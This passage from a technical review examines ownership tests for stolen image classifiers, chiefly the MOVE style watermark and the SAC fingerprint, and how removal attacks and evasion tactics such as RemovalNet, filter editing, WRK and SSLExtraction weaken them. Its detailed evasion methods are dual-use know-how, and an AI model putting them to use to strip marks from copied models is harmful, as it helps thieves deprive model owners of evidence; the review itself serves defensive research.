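Here *V* is the victim model, θ its parameters, *x* a plain image, *x′* a restyled one and *y* the correct label. The loss treats both kinds of image alike, so the victim learns to recognise ships in photographs and paintings.

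The owner also trains a benign version of the victim model on the unaltered images and never releases it. This version learns the same task without the style, so it provides a baseline for judging suspect models.

With a backdoor, the owner can check whether the suspect model returns the chosen wrong label. MOVE has no such label to check for, since the correct label for a restyled image of a ship is still "ship". The owner therefore trains a meta-classifier that takes a description of how a model responds to a restyled image and scores how much that model resembles the marked victim.

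### The white-box meta-classifier

When the owner has the suspect's parameters, the meta-classifier takes the signs of the loss gradient as its input:

g(x′) = sign(∇_θ loss(f_θ(x′), y)).

Here *f* is the model under examination. If the gradient's entries for three parameters are 0.03, −0.2 and 0.0001, the meta-classifier receives +1, −1 and +1, which show only whether increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The owner computes this list of signs for every restyled training image, once with the victim and once with the twin, and trains the meta-classifier to tell the two models' lists apart. The idea is that a model that has already learned the style needs different adjustments from one that has not.

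The lists must have the same length and order, so the suspect needs the same architecture as the victim. If the architectures differ, the owner trains a new model with the suspect's architecture on the marked training set, uses it in place of the victim, and trains a matching twin.

Two networks with the same architecture do not necessarily have corresponding parameters. Hidden neurons can be reordered without changing a network's outputs, so the thousandth parameter of the victim and the thousandth parameter of a copy trained from scratch may have unrelated functions. Stolen duplicates of the model file and fine-tuned versions of it avoid this problem because they start from the victim's own parameters. For an extracted copy, it is unclear which pattern of signs could carry over, and the support for the method comes from the test results.

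### The black-box meta-classifier

An owner who can only query the suspect compares its posteriors for the plain and restyled versions of an image:

d(x, x′) = f(x′) − f(x).

Suppose a model returns 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer on a photograph of a cat. If it has learned the style, it might return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the painted version, a difference of −0.1, 0.1 and 0. A model that has never seen the style might return 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a difference of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

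One such difference gave the meta-classifier too little information to work well. Li and colleagues therefore use five versions of each restyled image: the image itself, its mirror image, and copies shifted right, down, and diagonally down to the right. They subtract the posterior for the plain photograph from the posterior for each version and join the five results into one list. With ten classes, this gives the meta-classifier 50 numbers per image.

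Each photograph takes six queries, one for the plain image and five for the restyled versions, so a test with 100 photographs takes 600. The suspect model can have any architecture, because the test doesn't use its parameters.

### Labels alone, and a registry of models

The black-box test needs full posteriors. Li and colleagues argue that no harmless watermark could work with labels alone. They call a watermark harmless only if the marked model's predictions are similar to those of the model the owner would have trained without it. They reason that labels cannot reveal a theft if they show no abnormal behaviour.

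This conclusion is too broad. The CAE fingerprint distinguished retrained copies from independent models by their labels, without requiring any change to the victim. The argument is also doubtful for MOVE itself, because models that behave similarly on ordinary images may still label restyled ones differently. In a later experiment in *Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a victim trained from scratch with MOVE's marking correctly labelled 88.17% of the restyled training images, while another that had failed to learn the style correctly labelled 17.54%. A copy made through queries might keep too little of this gap for a label-only test to detect, but that would need to be tested.

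The white-box test requires access to the accused company's model, which the company may refuse to hand over. Li and colleagues propose an official institute where companies would have to register every commercial model by its MD5 code, a short string computed from the model's file. In a dispute, the institute's staff could demand the file with the registered code and run the white-box test themselves. Owners would use the black-box test as a check before asking for arbitration. The code would show that the company had handed over the file it registered, but not that its public service runs on that file.

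### From scores to a verdict

The meta-classifier's score for a single image depends partly on which image the owner happens to pick. MOVE therefore draws *m* restyled images at random, obtains the meta-classifier's score for the suspect and for the twin on each, and applies a paired, one-sided t-test. If *d̄* is the average difference between the two scores and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, then

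t = d̄ / (s / √m).

A large *t* means that the suspect scores higher than the twin by an amount that is large compared with the variation between images. The owner converts *t* into a p-value and accuses the suspect if the p-value is below 0.01.

Suppose the meta-classifier gives only yes-or-no answers and flags the suspect on five of ten images and the twin on none. The differences are five ones and five zeros, so *d̄* is 0.5 and *s* is about 0.527. This gives t = 0.5 / (0.527 / √10) = 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.0075, which is just low enough for an accusation. With four flags instead of five, the p-value would be about 0.018, which is too high.

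In white-box tests with ten images, Li and colleagues report p-values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ for differences close to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Yes-or-no flags could not produce these p-values with so few images, so the calculation presumably used graded scores. If the suspect scores 0.4 on five images and 0.6 on the other five, while the twin scores 0 on all ten, the average difference is still 0.5, but *t* is 15 and the p-value is about 0.00000006. The meta-classifier's scores for the suspect are inconclusive on every image, and the p-value is tiny only because the twin scores consistently lower.

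The p-value also accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled. Because the owner compares the suspect with a single twin, the test does not measure how much independent models differ from one another.

### Results by type of theft

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet with 20 classes and 500 training images per class. Li and colleagues tried six kinds of theft. In distillation, as they call it, the thief has the victim's training data. Fine-tuning lasted for five passes over other images, which for CIFAR-10 were 500,000 small pictures from the TinyImages collection. To extract a copy by querying, the thief trained it for 20 passes over the victim's answers. According to the 2021 paper, the copies had the same architecture as the victim.

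Each cell in the table gives the average difference in score between the suspect and the twin, followed by the p-value. The black-box tests used 100 images and the white-box tests used 10, so their p-values are not comparable.

| Suspect | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet subset, white-box | ImageNet subset, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the file | 0.97 (10⁻⁷) | 0.84 (10⁻⁷⁴) | 0.90 (10⁻⁵) | 0.91 (10⁻¹³⁵) |
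| Distillation | 0.53 (10⁻⁷) | 0.54 (10⁻²⁴) | 0.61 (10⁻⁵) | 0.84 (10⁻⁸⁴) |
| Data-free distillation | 0.52 (10⁻⁵) | 0.39 (10⁻¹⁵) | 0.53 (10⁻⁴) | 0.88 (10⁻¹¹³) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.50 (10⁻⁶) | 0.37 (10⁻¹⁴) | 0.60 (10⁻⁵) | 0.74 (10⁻⁶²) |
| Extraction from labels | 0.52 (10⁻⁴) | 0.07 (10⁻³) | 0.55 (10⁻³) | 0.43 (10⁻¹²) |
| Extraction from posteriors | 0.54 (10⁻⁴) | 0.17 (10⁻⁶) | 0.55 (10⁻⁴) | 0.61 (10⁻³⁷) |
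| Independent model | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.0001 (0.98) | 0.00001 (0.99) | 0.0001 (0.97) |

MOVE identified the stolen model in all 24 tests and cleared the independent model in all four. The table has only one result per combination, so it does not show how much the scores would vary if the owner or the thief retrained their models. Guan and colleagues tested SAC on larger groups of copies, which give a better idea of this variation for that method.

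The weakest result came from the black-box test against extraction from labels on CIFAR-10, with an average difference of 0.07 and a p-value of about 0.001. With yes-or-no flags, this would correspond to seven flagged images out of a hundred. This case is also realistic, since neither side has more than query access to the other's model. The thief trained the copy on the victim's labels for ordinary pictures, and those labels carry little information about how the victim handles paintings.

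This result seems to depend heavily on the choice of painting. When Li and colleagues repeated the black-box tests on CIFAR-10 with two other style images, the difference for extraction from labels rose from 0.07 to 0.81 with one and 0.74 with the other. For fine-tuned copies it fell from 0.37 to 0.19 and 0.21. The paper calls these changes "some fluctuations", but the rise to 0.81 turns a marginal detection into a very clear one. Some paintings may leave a more durable trace, or the scores may vary a lot from one training run to the next. An owner could test this before release by extracting copies from several marked models, then keep the model whose mark survives best.

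Li and colleagues ran three other watermarks through the same tests:

- The white-square backdoor.
- Gradient matching, which makes subtle changes to training images so that the victim learns a chosen mistake.
- Entangled watermarks (the EWE of Guan and colleagues' comparison), which train the victim to use the same internal features for the watermark as for its ordinary task, so that a copy should pick up both.

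All three detected an exact copy of the file, but none detected a copy made by extraction from labels or posteriors, on either dataset. For entangled watermarks, the white-box comparison on CIFAR-10 gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.64 against the two kinds of extraction. Guan and colleagues found the same watermark much more effective than this, perhaps because their thief's queries came from the same collection as the victim's training data. Both groups also compared the watermark with a method of their own.

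### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues removed one component at a time to see how much each contributes to the white-box version.

When the meta-classifier received the gradients themselves instead of only their signs, the average difference for extraction from labels on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.52 to 0.08. The other query-based and fine-tuned copies showed similar drops. Li and colleagues think the direction of the gradient carries more information than its size.

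Li and colleagues tested the role of the painted style by replacing it with a white square on the chosen training images and leaving the rest of MOVE unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the p-value for distillation rose from 10⁻⁷ to 0.17, so the test missed that copy. The p-value for extraction from labels and from posteriors rose only from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and the test still detected both. On the ImageNet subset, the test missed both distillation (p = 0.13) and extraction from labels (p = 0.02). Li and colleagues suggest that the style survives copying better than the square because networks readily learn textures and the style covers the whole image.

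They also used a meta-classifier to look for the ordinary backdoor, instead of checking for the chosen wrong label. The p-value fell from 0.22 to 10⁻⁶¹ for data-free distillation on CIFAR-10, and from 0.20 to 10⁻⁵⁰ for extraction from labels. If these results are right, a copy can retain traces of a backdoor after the trigger has stopped working, and the earlier experiment failed partly because it tested for the chosen label instead of those traces.

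That last comparison warrants caution. A p-value of 10⁻⁶¹ from ten images would require the ten differences to agree to within about one part in a million, which suggests that the meta-classifier gave nearly the same score to every image. The published results for this experiment also do not include an independent model, which would expose a meta-classifier that gives a high score to any model other than the twin. Such a meta-classifier would produce the same tiny p-values. The comparison between the square and the painting also lacks an independent model.

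Li and colleagues also tested whether MOVE detects the style or merely the particular images that the victim memorised. They restyled test images that no model had seen in training and used them for the white-box verification. The results hardly changed. For extraction from labels on CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.52 with both sets of images. An owner can therefore make new test images for every dispute, and a thief gains little by learning which training images the owner restyled.

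### The cost in accuracy

The marking has little effect on the victim's ordinary performance, changing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that the model trained on plain images was 91.99% accurate and the marked model 91.79%. The MOVE paper reverses these figures, which would mean the marking slightly improved accuracy. The 2021 order is probably correct, since both papers give 91.99% for the unmarked model in the backdoor experiment.

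On the ImageNet subset, accuracy fell from 82.40% to 80.40%. The marked model got 20 more of the 1,000 test images wrong, and a gap of that size could be partly chance. Repainting a larger share of the training set strengthens the white-box evidence but may lower the victim's accuracy further. In the black-box tests, a larger share did not reliably help.

### Attempts to hide the mark

A thief can steal twice, first from the victim and then from the stolen copy, so that the final model is further removed from the victim. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using two rounds of data-free distillation with the same architecture. The white-box p-value rose from 10⁻⁷ for the victim to 10⁻⁵ after one round and 10⁻⁴ after two.

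The paper also tests a harder sequence, in which the thief extracts a copy from posteriors and then applies data-free distillation to that copy, changing the architecture each time. After the second theft, the white-box p-value was 0.01. The paper counts this as a detection, although its rule requires a value below 0.01. The black-box test, which used a larger sample of images, gave a p-value of 10⁻³.

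A simpler way to disguise a stolen model is to fine-tune it on clean images. A network that trains on new examples tends to forget some of what it learned earlier, so this might remove the style. Li and colleagues took copies made by four kinds of theft and fine-tuned them on up to 20% of the owner's unaltered training images, more than most thieves could expect to have. The evidence of theft weakened as the share grew, but the p-value stayed below 0.01 throughout.

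They also checked whether tools for finding backdoors would notice the marking:

- Saliency maps show which parts of an image influence a prediction most. For the backdoored model they highlighted the white square, while for MOVE they followed the outline of the object.
- STRIP lays other pictures over a suspicious image and measures how much the predictions vary. A backdoor forces the same answer every time, so the entropy, a measure of this variation, was only 0.01 for images with the square. It was 1.15 for MOVE's images on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the ImageNet subset.
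- Trigger synthesis tries to reconstruct the secret pattern from the model. It recovered something like the square from the backdoored model and only meaningless patterns from MOVE's victim.

All three tools search for a pattern that forces a particular answer, which MOVE does not use. The results provide little evidence of how MOVE would fare against a thief who knows the owner has planted a style and tries to remove it.

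### Victims built on a pre-trained model

Li and colleagues trained their victim models from scratch, but many owners fine-tune a large network already trained on a general collection of images, which takes less computation and usually gives a more accurate model. Zhu and colleagues, including the two lead researchers on MOVE, found that a model fine-tuned this way may not learn the planted features.

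Three victim models were trained on the same marked CIFAR-10 data, with 10% of the images restyled. One started from scratch and another from a network trained on ImageNet. The third also started from the ImageNet network, but was first trained for ten passes on randomly relabelled images to erase some of what it had learned.

| Victim's starting point | Accuracy on restyled training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images | MOVE's p-value for an exact copy |
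|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 88.17% | 92.07% | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Pre-trained, then partly unlearned | 42.45% | 87.50% | 10⁻⁴ |
| Pre-trained | 17.54% | 93.16% | 0.55 |

The pre-trained victim did little better than chance on the paintings it had trained on. MOVE could not recognise even an exact copy of this victim, because the victim had barely learned the planted feature. Zhu and colleagues think the network's existing knowledge interferes with learning the style. Unlearning helped the network learn it but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.66 points. An owner can detect the problem before release by measuring the victim's accuracy on restyled images.

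The results were only partly better with CLIP, a widely used network trained on pairs of images and captions. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on marked data and ran the black-box version of MOVE. The test recognised exact and fine-tuned copies, which a thief makes from the model's file, with p-values of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, even though the average difference in score was only about 0.0001. It missed extraction from labels on both CIFAR-10 (p = 0.17) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet (p = 0.44). For extraction from posteriors, the p-value was 0.01 on CIFAR-10, right at the threshold, and 0.56 on the ImageNet subset.

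Some of the same researchers have since looked for other kinds of harmless evidence. *Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the mark in a model's feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Holmes, which Zhu and colleagues propose for fine-tuned models, plants nothing in the victim. The owner takes the 10% of training images that the victim has learned best and fine-tunes a duplicate of the victim with a backdoor on those images, to disrupt what it learned from them. Subtracting the duplicate's posterior from the victim's then isolates what the victim learned from its own data. For contrast, the owner fine-tunes another model on the half of the data that the victim learned least well, and subtracts the duplicate's posterior from that model's. The owner then trains a meta-classifier to distinguish the two sets of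 differences.

Holmes detected all six kinds of theft from the CLIP victims on both datasets and flagged neither independent model. Its margin was again smallest for extraction from labels on CIFAR-10, where the average difference was 0.05 and the p-value was 10⁻⁴.

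## Can a thief remove the signs of copying?

Most tests of SAC and MOVE so far come from the papers that introduced them, and the thieves in those tests did not try to evade the method being tested. Other researchers have since rerun SAC and found that it misses many copies on harder data. No independent group appears to have rerun MOVE, and no published attack seems to target either method specifically. Several recent attacks do remove similar fingerprints and watermarks, usually lowering accuracy by a few points or less, and how they work gives some idea of how SAC and MOVE would fare against them.

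### SAC in other researchers' hands

Godinot and colleagues reimplemented SAC and set its threshold so that it would wrongly accuse at most 5% of independent models. The table shows the share of stolen models that each method caught with 100 queries. "Shared mistakes" is their own simpler test, which checks whether the suspect repeats the victim's errors.

| Theft | SAC | Shared mistakes | IPGuard |
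|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 92% | 91% | 94% |
| Extraction from posteriors | 81% | 78% | 64% |
| Extraction from labels | 59% | 46% | 12% |
| Extraction from labels, then adversarial training | 100% | 92% | 2% |

Guan and colleagues had reported a perfect AUC for extraction from labels on CIFAR-10. The fall to 59% is probably because the two rows for ordinary extraction include models from ModelReuse, an older benchmark of dog and flower classifiers. The adversarially trained copies come only from the CIFAR-10 benchmark that Guan and colleagues built, which would explain why adversarial training seems to make copies easier to catch. On that benchmark, copies and independent models differed clearly in how often they repeated the victim's mistakes, while on ModelReuse the two groups overlapped heavily.

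Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, also tested SAC on dogs and flowers. The average distance from the victim model was 0.079 for reused models and 0.080 for independent ones on the dog photographs, and 0.081 and 0.094 on flowers. They conclude that SAC poorly distinguishes models that do the same task, even when no one is attacking it. They were promoting a rival fingerprint, and an average over several kinds of reuse can hide some that are easy to detect. Still, their result agrees with the overlap that Godinot and colleagues found.

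*IrisFP* (2026) proposes a new fingerprint based on adversarial examples. It cites SAC without testing it, but does test the shared-mistakes method, which uses the same kind of images as SAC-w. Against copies made by distillation, that method's AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.89 on five datasets with one victim architecture, and was 0.54 for a larger, pre-trained victim. IrisFP itself reached only 0.66 for the larger victim. SAC might do somewhat better than the shared-mistakes method, as it did in the table above, because it compares whole posteriors.

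MOVE has had no comparable check. The rerun by Zhu and colleagues was not independent, and it mainly concerned pre-trained victim models that fail to learn the mark rather than thieves who remove it.

### Does a useful copy have to resemble the victim?

SAC is based on the assumption that a useful copy will share the victim's pattern of similarities between inputs. However, SAC has to rely on inputs where competent models differ, and a thief gains little from agreeing with the victim on those. If the victim labels a particular cat "dog", a copy that labels it "cat" is the better product. Independent models also show that a classifier can be accurate without the victim's pattern.

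A copy therefore inherits this pattern as a side effect of training on the victim's answers, and the practical question is how hard the pattern is to remove. *RemovalNet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence. Its attack needs a model's parameters, but a thief with only query access can extract a copy first and then attack that copy.

RemovalNet retrains the model on a small set of images and changes its behaviour at two levels. Inside the network, the attack looks for a new pattern of activity *z* that lies far from the original pattern *z′* but still leads to the same label, by minimising

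cross-entropy(label, prediction from z) − log ‖z − z′‖.

The thief then trains the model to produce the new pattern. At the output, the attack blends the model's scores for each image with its scores for a very different image, but keeps the top label the same.

Suppose a model returns 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer on one picture, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 on another. Mixing 60% of the first posterior with 40% of the second gives 0.44, 0.14 and 0.42. The top label is still "cat", but the cosine similarity between the first picture's posterior and the second's has risen from 0.20 to 0.72. (RemovalNet blends the scores before the network converts them into probabilities, but the effect is similar.)

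Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four fingerprinting methods, including ModelDiff, which is closely related to SAC. As they define it, ModelDiff lists the distances between a model's outputs on every pair of test inputs and compares the suspect's list with the victim's. The table shows the suspect's similarity to the victim, where 1 means the two lists are proportional. The thief had a small part of the victim's training data.

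| Task | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Similarity, distilled copy | Similarity after attack | Similarity, independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 87.2% | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Skin lesions | 98.8% | 97.3% | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 71.1% | 69.4% | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The attacked models were no more similar to the victim than independent models were, and none of the four methods identified any of them. On CIFAR-10 the attack also worked with images from another collection, at an accuracy of 86.8%.

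No one has published a test of RemovalNet against SAC. It would probably work when the owner compares posteriors, since a model's pairwise distances and pairwise cosine similarities contain much the same information. But it might not, because ModelDiff uses adversarial examples as test inputs, while SAC uses natural or lightly altered images, which made copies easier to detect in Guan and colleagues' experiments. RemovalNet's effect on MOVE is harder to predict. RemovalNet never trains on paintings, so it does not target the style directly, but changing the network's internal activity would also change the gradient signs that MOVE's white-box test uses.

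### Editing the weights directly

*Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a removal attack that requires no training. It changes a network's filters, the small grids of weights that the network slides across an image. The attacker uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite each filter as a sum of waves, some varying slowly across the grid and others rapidly. The attacker then replaces the coefficients of the rapid waves with a constant and transforms the filter back.

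On a CIFAR-10 classifier this lowered accuracy from 88.33% to 87.61%. The rate at which IPGuard recognised the model fell from 100% to 39.1%, and the rates for three other fingerprints fell to between 45% and 52%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the rapid waves hold fine details that shape the decision boundary but contribute little to accuracy.

They did not test SAC or MOVE. SAC's good results against pruning and fine-tuning offer little reassurance, because IPGuard also detected nearly all pruned and fine-tuned copies but failed here. SAC may be vulnerable because it works best with images that are hard for a model to classify, and small shifts in the decision boundary affect those most. MOVE may be vulnerable because a model's early filters detect colours and textures, which the painted style changes. Damaging the filters' fine detail could therefore weaken the model's response to the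 style. Both predictions are inferences from how the attack and the defences work.

### Breaking a watermark's boundary

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Class-feature Watermark*, designed an attack for watermarks that survive extraction. Their Watermark Removal attacK (WRK) uses the stolen copy's parameters and, for CIFAR-10, 5% as many ordinary images as the victim had for training. It works as follows:

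1. The thief adds a large adversarial alteration to some of the ordinary images and gives the altered images random labels.
2. The thief resets the copy's final layer.
3. The thief fine-tunes the copy on the ordinary and altered images together, with a penalty that pushes the final layer away from its old weights.

Most of these watermarks rely on images that look like ordinary ones but carry a different label, so the model has to draw a boundary between each original and its marked version. Training on altered images with random labels disrupts the regions where these boundaries lie. When Xiao and colleagues used the WRK attack on a victim model carrying the entangled watermark EWE, the share of marked images that received the chosen label fell from 99.88% to 8.75%, while accuracy fell only from 91.98% to 91.44%. For MEA-Defender, another watermark built to survive extraction, the share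 fell from 96.50% to 7.64%. They state that WRK pushed every watermark's share below that of an unmarked model, but their own figures contradict this for MEA-Defender, where the unmarked model's share was 0.96%.

MOVE's restyled images keep their correct labels, so WRK has no boundary of this kind to break. It could still weaken MOVE indirectly, since the new final layer may change how posteriors shift between a photograph and its painted version. SAC is probably more vulnerable, because WRK changes a model's answers most on unusual inputs such as SAC-m's collages. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses smaller alterations and keeps the original labels, already made copies harder for SAC-m to detect. No one has tested WRK on either method.

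Xiao and colleagues' replacement watermark supports part of SAC's reasoning. The owner collects images from many classes unrelated to the task, such as 250 images for a CIFAR-10 victim, and trains the victim to treat them all as one extra class. In one test, only 19.6% of these images still received the extra label after WRK, but the network's internal representations of them stayed close together, and many of them received the same new label. The owner can therefore check whether the model still groups the images by counting how many receive either the extra label or the new one.

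On copies of the CIFAR-10 victim, this count was 94% or 88% of the images, depending on the extraction attack, and fell to 79% or 75% after WRK. An unmarked model scored 12%. The lowest result was 65%, on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, although the paper's abstract gives 70.15% as the minimum. The mark lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for the CIFAR-10 victim and by 2.7 points for a victim trained on a small subset of ImageNet.

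These results show that similarities between inputs can outlast the labels. However, Xiao and colleagues trained the victim specifically to keep the marked images together. Without that training and a second term that ties the mark to the main task, the images' representations varied almost four times as much in the extracted copy. SAC doesn't change the victim's training, so the similarities it measures may be less durable.

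### Copies that never learn the mark

A thief may not have to remove the watermark if the copy never picks it up. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens when the marked data is too different from the victim model's main task. A large network has enough capacity to learn the two with different neurons. The thief's queries resemble ordinary data and mostly activate the neurons for the main task, so the copy learns that task without the mark. In a victim model that Yang and colleagues marked with abstract art, the marked images and ordinary images did activate separate sets of neurons.

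DeepTracer's remedy is to make marked images from the task's own classes. It shrinks images from four classes, joins them into one image and trains the victim model to assign the result to an unlikely fifth class. An extra loss term pulls the model's outputs for these marked images towards its outputs for ordinary images of that fifth class. The marked images then activated nearly the same neurons as ordinary ones, and marking a CIFAR-10 victim model did not reduce its accuracy.

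By this account, MOVE lies between the two cases. A painted ship still has the shape and label of a ship, so the victim model can reuse much of what it learned from photographs, but the colours and textures are new. This fits the very uneven results that Li and colleagues got with different paintings. They could test the explanation by measuring how much the neurons activated by paintings and photographs overlap. SAC avoids the problem because it adds no separate task that the copy could fail to learn, and its collages are made from pieces of ordinary images, much like DeepTracer's.

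*Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (Luan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents SSLExtraction, an extraction attack that makes inheritance even less likely. The thief first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, on unlabelled images from another source. The encoder learns to give similar numbers to altered versions of the same picture. The thief then collects labels from the victim model and trains a simple classifier to map the encoder's numbers to those labels. Only the labels come from the victim, so most of what the copy learns about images comes from elsewhere.

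The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where the thief used the whole training set as queries. A separate selection step can reduce the number of queries needed.

| Watermark | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Mark in victim | Mark in copy | Mark in unmarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | 87.81% | 88.02% | 100% | 5.39% | 0.64% |
| MEA-Defender | 86.08% | 87.47% | 100% | 2.33% | 1.40% |
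| EWE | 86.10% | 88.74% | 26.88% | 5.50% | 0.52% |

The thief lost no accuracy. By comparison, a copy made with Knockoff Nets kept 52% of the margin-based mark and 58% of MEA-Defender's. How much of a mark survives depends heavily on how the thief extracts the copy, and *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* found the same for marks in language models.

SSLExtraction challenges SAC's assumption more directly than the other attacks here, though no one has tried it on SAC. The similarities between the copy's outputs would come largely from the encoder, and a simple classifier has limited capacity to reproduce the victim's individual mistakes. SAC already missed 41% of ordinary copies extracted from labels in Godinot and colleagues' tests, so it would probably miss a larger share of copies made with SSLExtraction.

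For MOVE, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The encoder isn't trained on the owner's paintings, which should weaken the mark. But it is trained on some pictures with changed or removed colours, so it may learn on its own to handle unfamiliar styles well. The copy might then respond to paintings much as the marked victim does, for reasons unrelated to the theft.

### Cheaper ways to avoid detection

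A thief can also change how the copy is trained or how the finished service answers, without a specialised removal attack. Few of these tactics have been tried on SAC or MOVE.

| Tactic | SAC | MOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing independently labelled data into the extraction set | No known test | No known test; the mark survived later fine-tuning on clean images |
| Combining several stolen models | No known test | No known test |
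| Copying in stages | Extraction followed by adversarial training, but not repeated extraction | Two thefts in a row, with borderline white-box evidence in the harder case |
| Returning only labels from the stolen service | Tested; fails on fully retrained copies for a new task | Black-box test cannot run |
| Recognising and refusing test queries | No known test | No known test |

Mixing in other data can correct mistakes the copy would otherwise learn from the victim. Suppose a thief trains on both the victim's posterior *y* and the true label *t* for an image, giving the true label a weight *s*. The copy's loss is then lowest when it returns (1 − s)y + st. If the victim gives a cat image 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for deer, equal weights (s = 0.5) produce a target of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, so cat now scores highest. The thief has to pay for labels, though, and SAC's test images will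 usually differ from the labelled ones, so some of the victim's mistakes would remain.

Stealing from several companies dilutes each victim's influence. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) proposes a service that consults several stolen models for every query, so that each owner can confirm only part of a watermark. If one victim's model makes an error that two others avoid, a majority vote would remove it, which would weaken SAC. Combining models would also weaken MOVE if only one of the three had learned the style. Suppose that, on a painted cat, the marked model's probabilities shift by −0.1, 0.1 and 0, and those of the two unmarked models each shift by −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average shift is −0.37, 0.10 and 0.27, much closer to the unmarked models' shift. The thief must steal more models, but combining good models often improves accuracy.

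Returning only labels is simpler and does not reduce the stolen model's accuracy. MOVE's black-box test would then fail because it needs the suspect model's full posteriors, and the owner would have to obtain the model's parameters instead. Li and colleagues' results for "extraction from labels" do not cover this case, because the suspect model in those experiments still returned posteriors to the owner, and only the victim model's posteriors were hidden from the thief.

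A thief may also try to recognise the owner's test. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, notes that a service can screen for unlikely inputs and refuse them or change the answers. *DAWN* (2019) considers a thief who stores the queries used for the theft and answers differently if anyone sends them again. The owner can defeat an exact lookup by adding a little noise to the images. SAC and MOVE do not depend on the thief's old queries, so a thief would have to recognise the type of image.

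*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) suggests that an owner may find it difficult to stop a thief from recognising test queries. It studies providers that secretly modify a model they host, and proves that test inputs especially sensitive to such modifications must differ statistically from genuine inputs. SAC has a similar problem because it needs images on which independent models disagree, though its compressed photographs should attract little notice. MOVE's queries look easier to recognise, since most of them are paintings. A service for ordinary photographs could refuse paintings and inconvenience few customers. Spreading the queries over several accounts and days would not disguise their style.

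## Could an independently trained model be wrongly called stolen?

Ownership tests measure resemblance, and independently trained models for the same task often resemble each other. One well-known test, dataset inference, has flagged models with high confidence even though they were trained independently of the victim. SAC and MOVE have fewer reported false accusations, but their developers tested them on too few independent models to support a claim such as "one false accusation in a hundred".

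### Why honest models resemble each other

Shared training data is the most obvious cause of a false accusation. Two companies may use the same public collection, or different images from the same kind of source. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two firms that buy synthetic financial data from one vendor. Each gets its own records, but both sets follow the same patterns. Independently trained models may also share mistakes that are natural for the task, such as confusing cats with dogs.

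A shared architecture can add to the resemblance, since networks of the same design tend to misclassify similar images. Starting from the same pretrained network is probably a bigger problem. Suppose two companies download the same public network, freeze it, and each train a new last layer on their own photographs. Both products compute the same internal features for every image, so if two images have similar features, each product will tend to give them similar posteriors. SAC's distance between the products could then be small even though neither company copied the other. An owner can allow for this by setting the threshold with independent models built on the same pretrained network.

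### How dataset inference works

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) base *Dataset Inference* on the fact that training pushes a classifier's decision boundary away from its training examples. They expect a copy to inherit some of this distance, even if the thief never saw the owner's data. The owner therefore checks whether the suspect model's boundary is further from the owner's private training images than from similar public images.

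1. The owner measures the distance from each image to the victim's boundary. With query access only, this means adding noise to the image in a random direction, a step at a time, until the label changes. Thirty such walks give 30 distances per image.
2. The owner trains a small meta-classifier to tell private images from public ones by these distances.
3. The owner repeats the measurements on the suspect and feeds them to the meta-classifier.
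4. A one-sided t-test compares the average score for private images with the average for public images. The result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

The method needs only labels and doesn't change how the victim model is trained, but using 100 images can take up to 30,000 queries. With ten private images, the query-only version gave p-values of about 10⁻⁴ for copies extracted from a CIFAR-10 model. On CIFAR-100 the p-values were about 0.1, which is too weak to support an accusation.

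Maini and colleagues explain the idea with a simple linear classifier. Each input has a part that determines its label and *D* other numbers that are pure noise with variance σ². Training on *m* examples adds each example's noise, multiplied by its label, to the weights. When the trained classifier is run on one of those examples, the example's noise is multiplied by the copy of it in the weights. This makes the margin, the signed score for the correct label, higher by *Dσ²* on average than it is for an unseen example.

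The boost is hard to detect in a single example because noise from all the other examples makes the margin vary by about √(mD)σ². With 50,000 training examples and 900 noise dimensions, the boost is 900σ², while the variation is about 6,700σ². Averaging over many private examples makes the boost detectable.

Szyller and colleagues worked out what happens if the owner reveals only *k* private examples. With the cut-off halfway between the values expected for stolen and honest models, the chance of flagging an honest model is

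1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For the figures above and ten examples, this is 44%. The owner would need about 2,400 examples to bring it down to 1%.

This calculation overstates the risk of a false accusation, because dataset inference does not put its cut-off halfway. Its t-test returns "inconclusive" when the evidence is weak, so in the linear example a small sample should mostly lead to missed thefts.

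### Tests on separate halves of CIFAR-10

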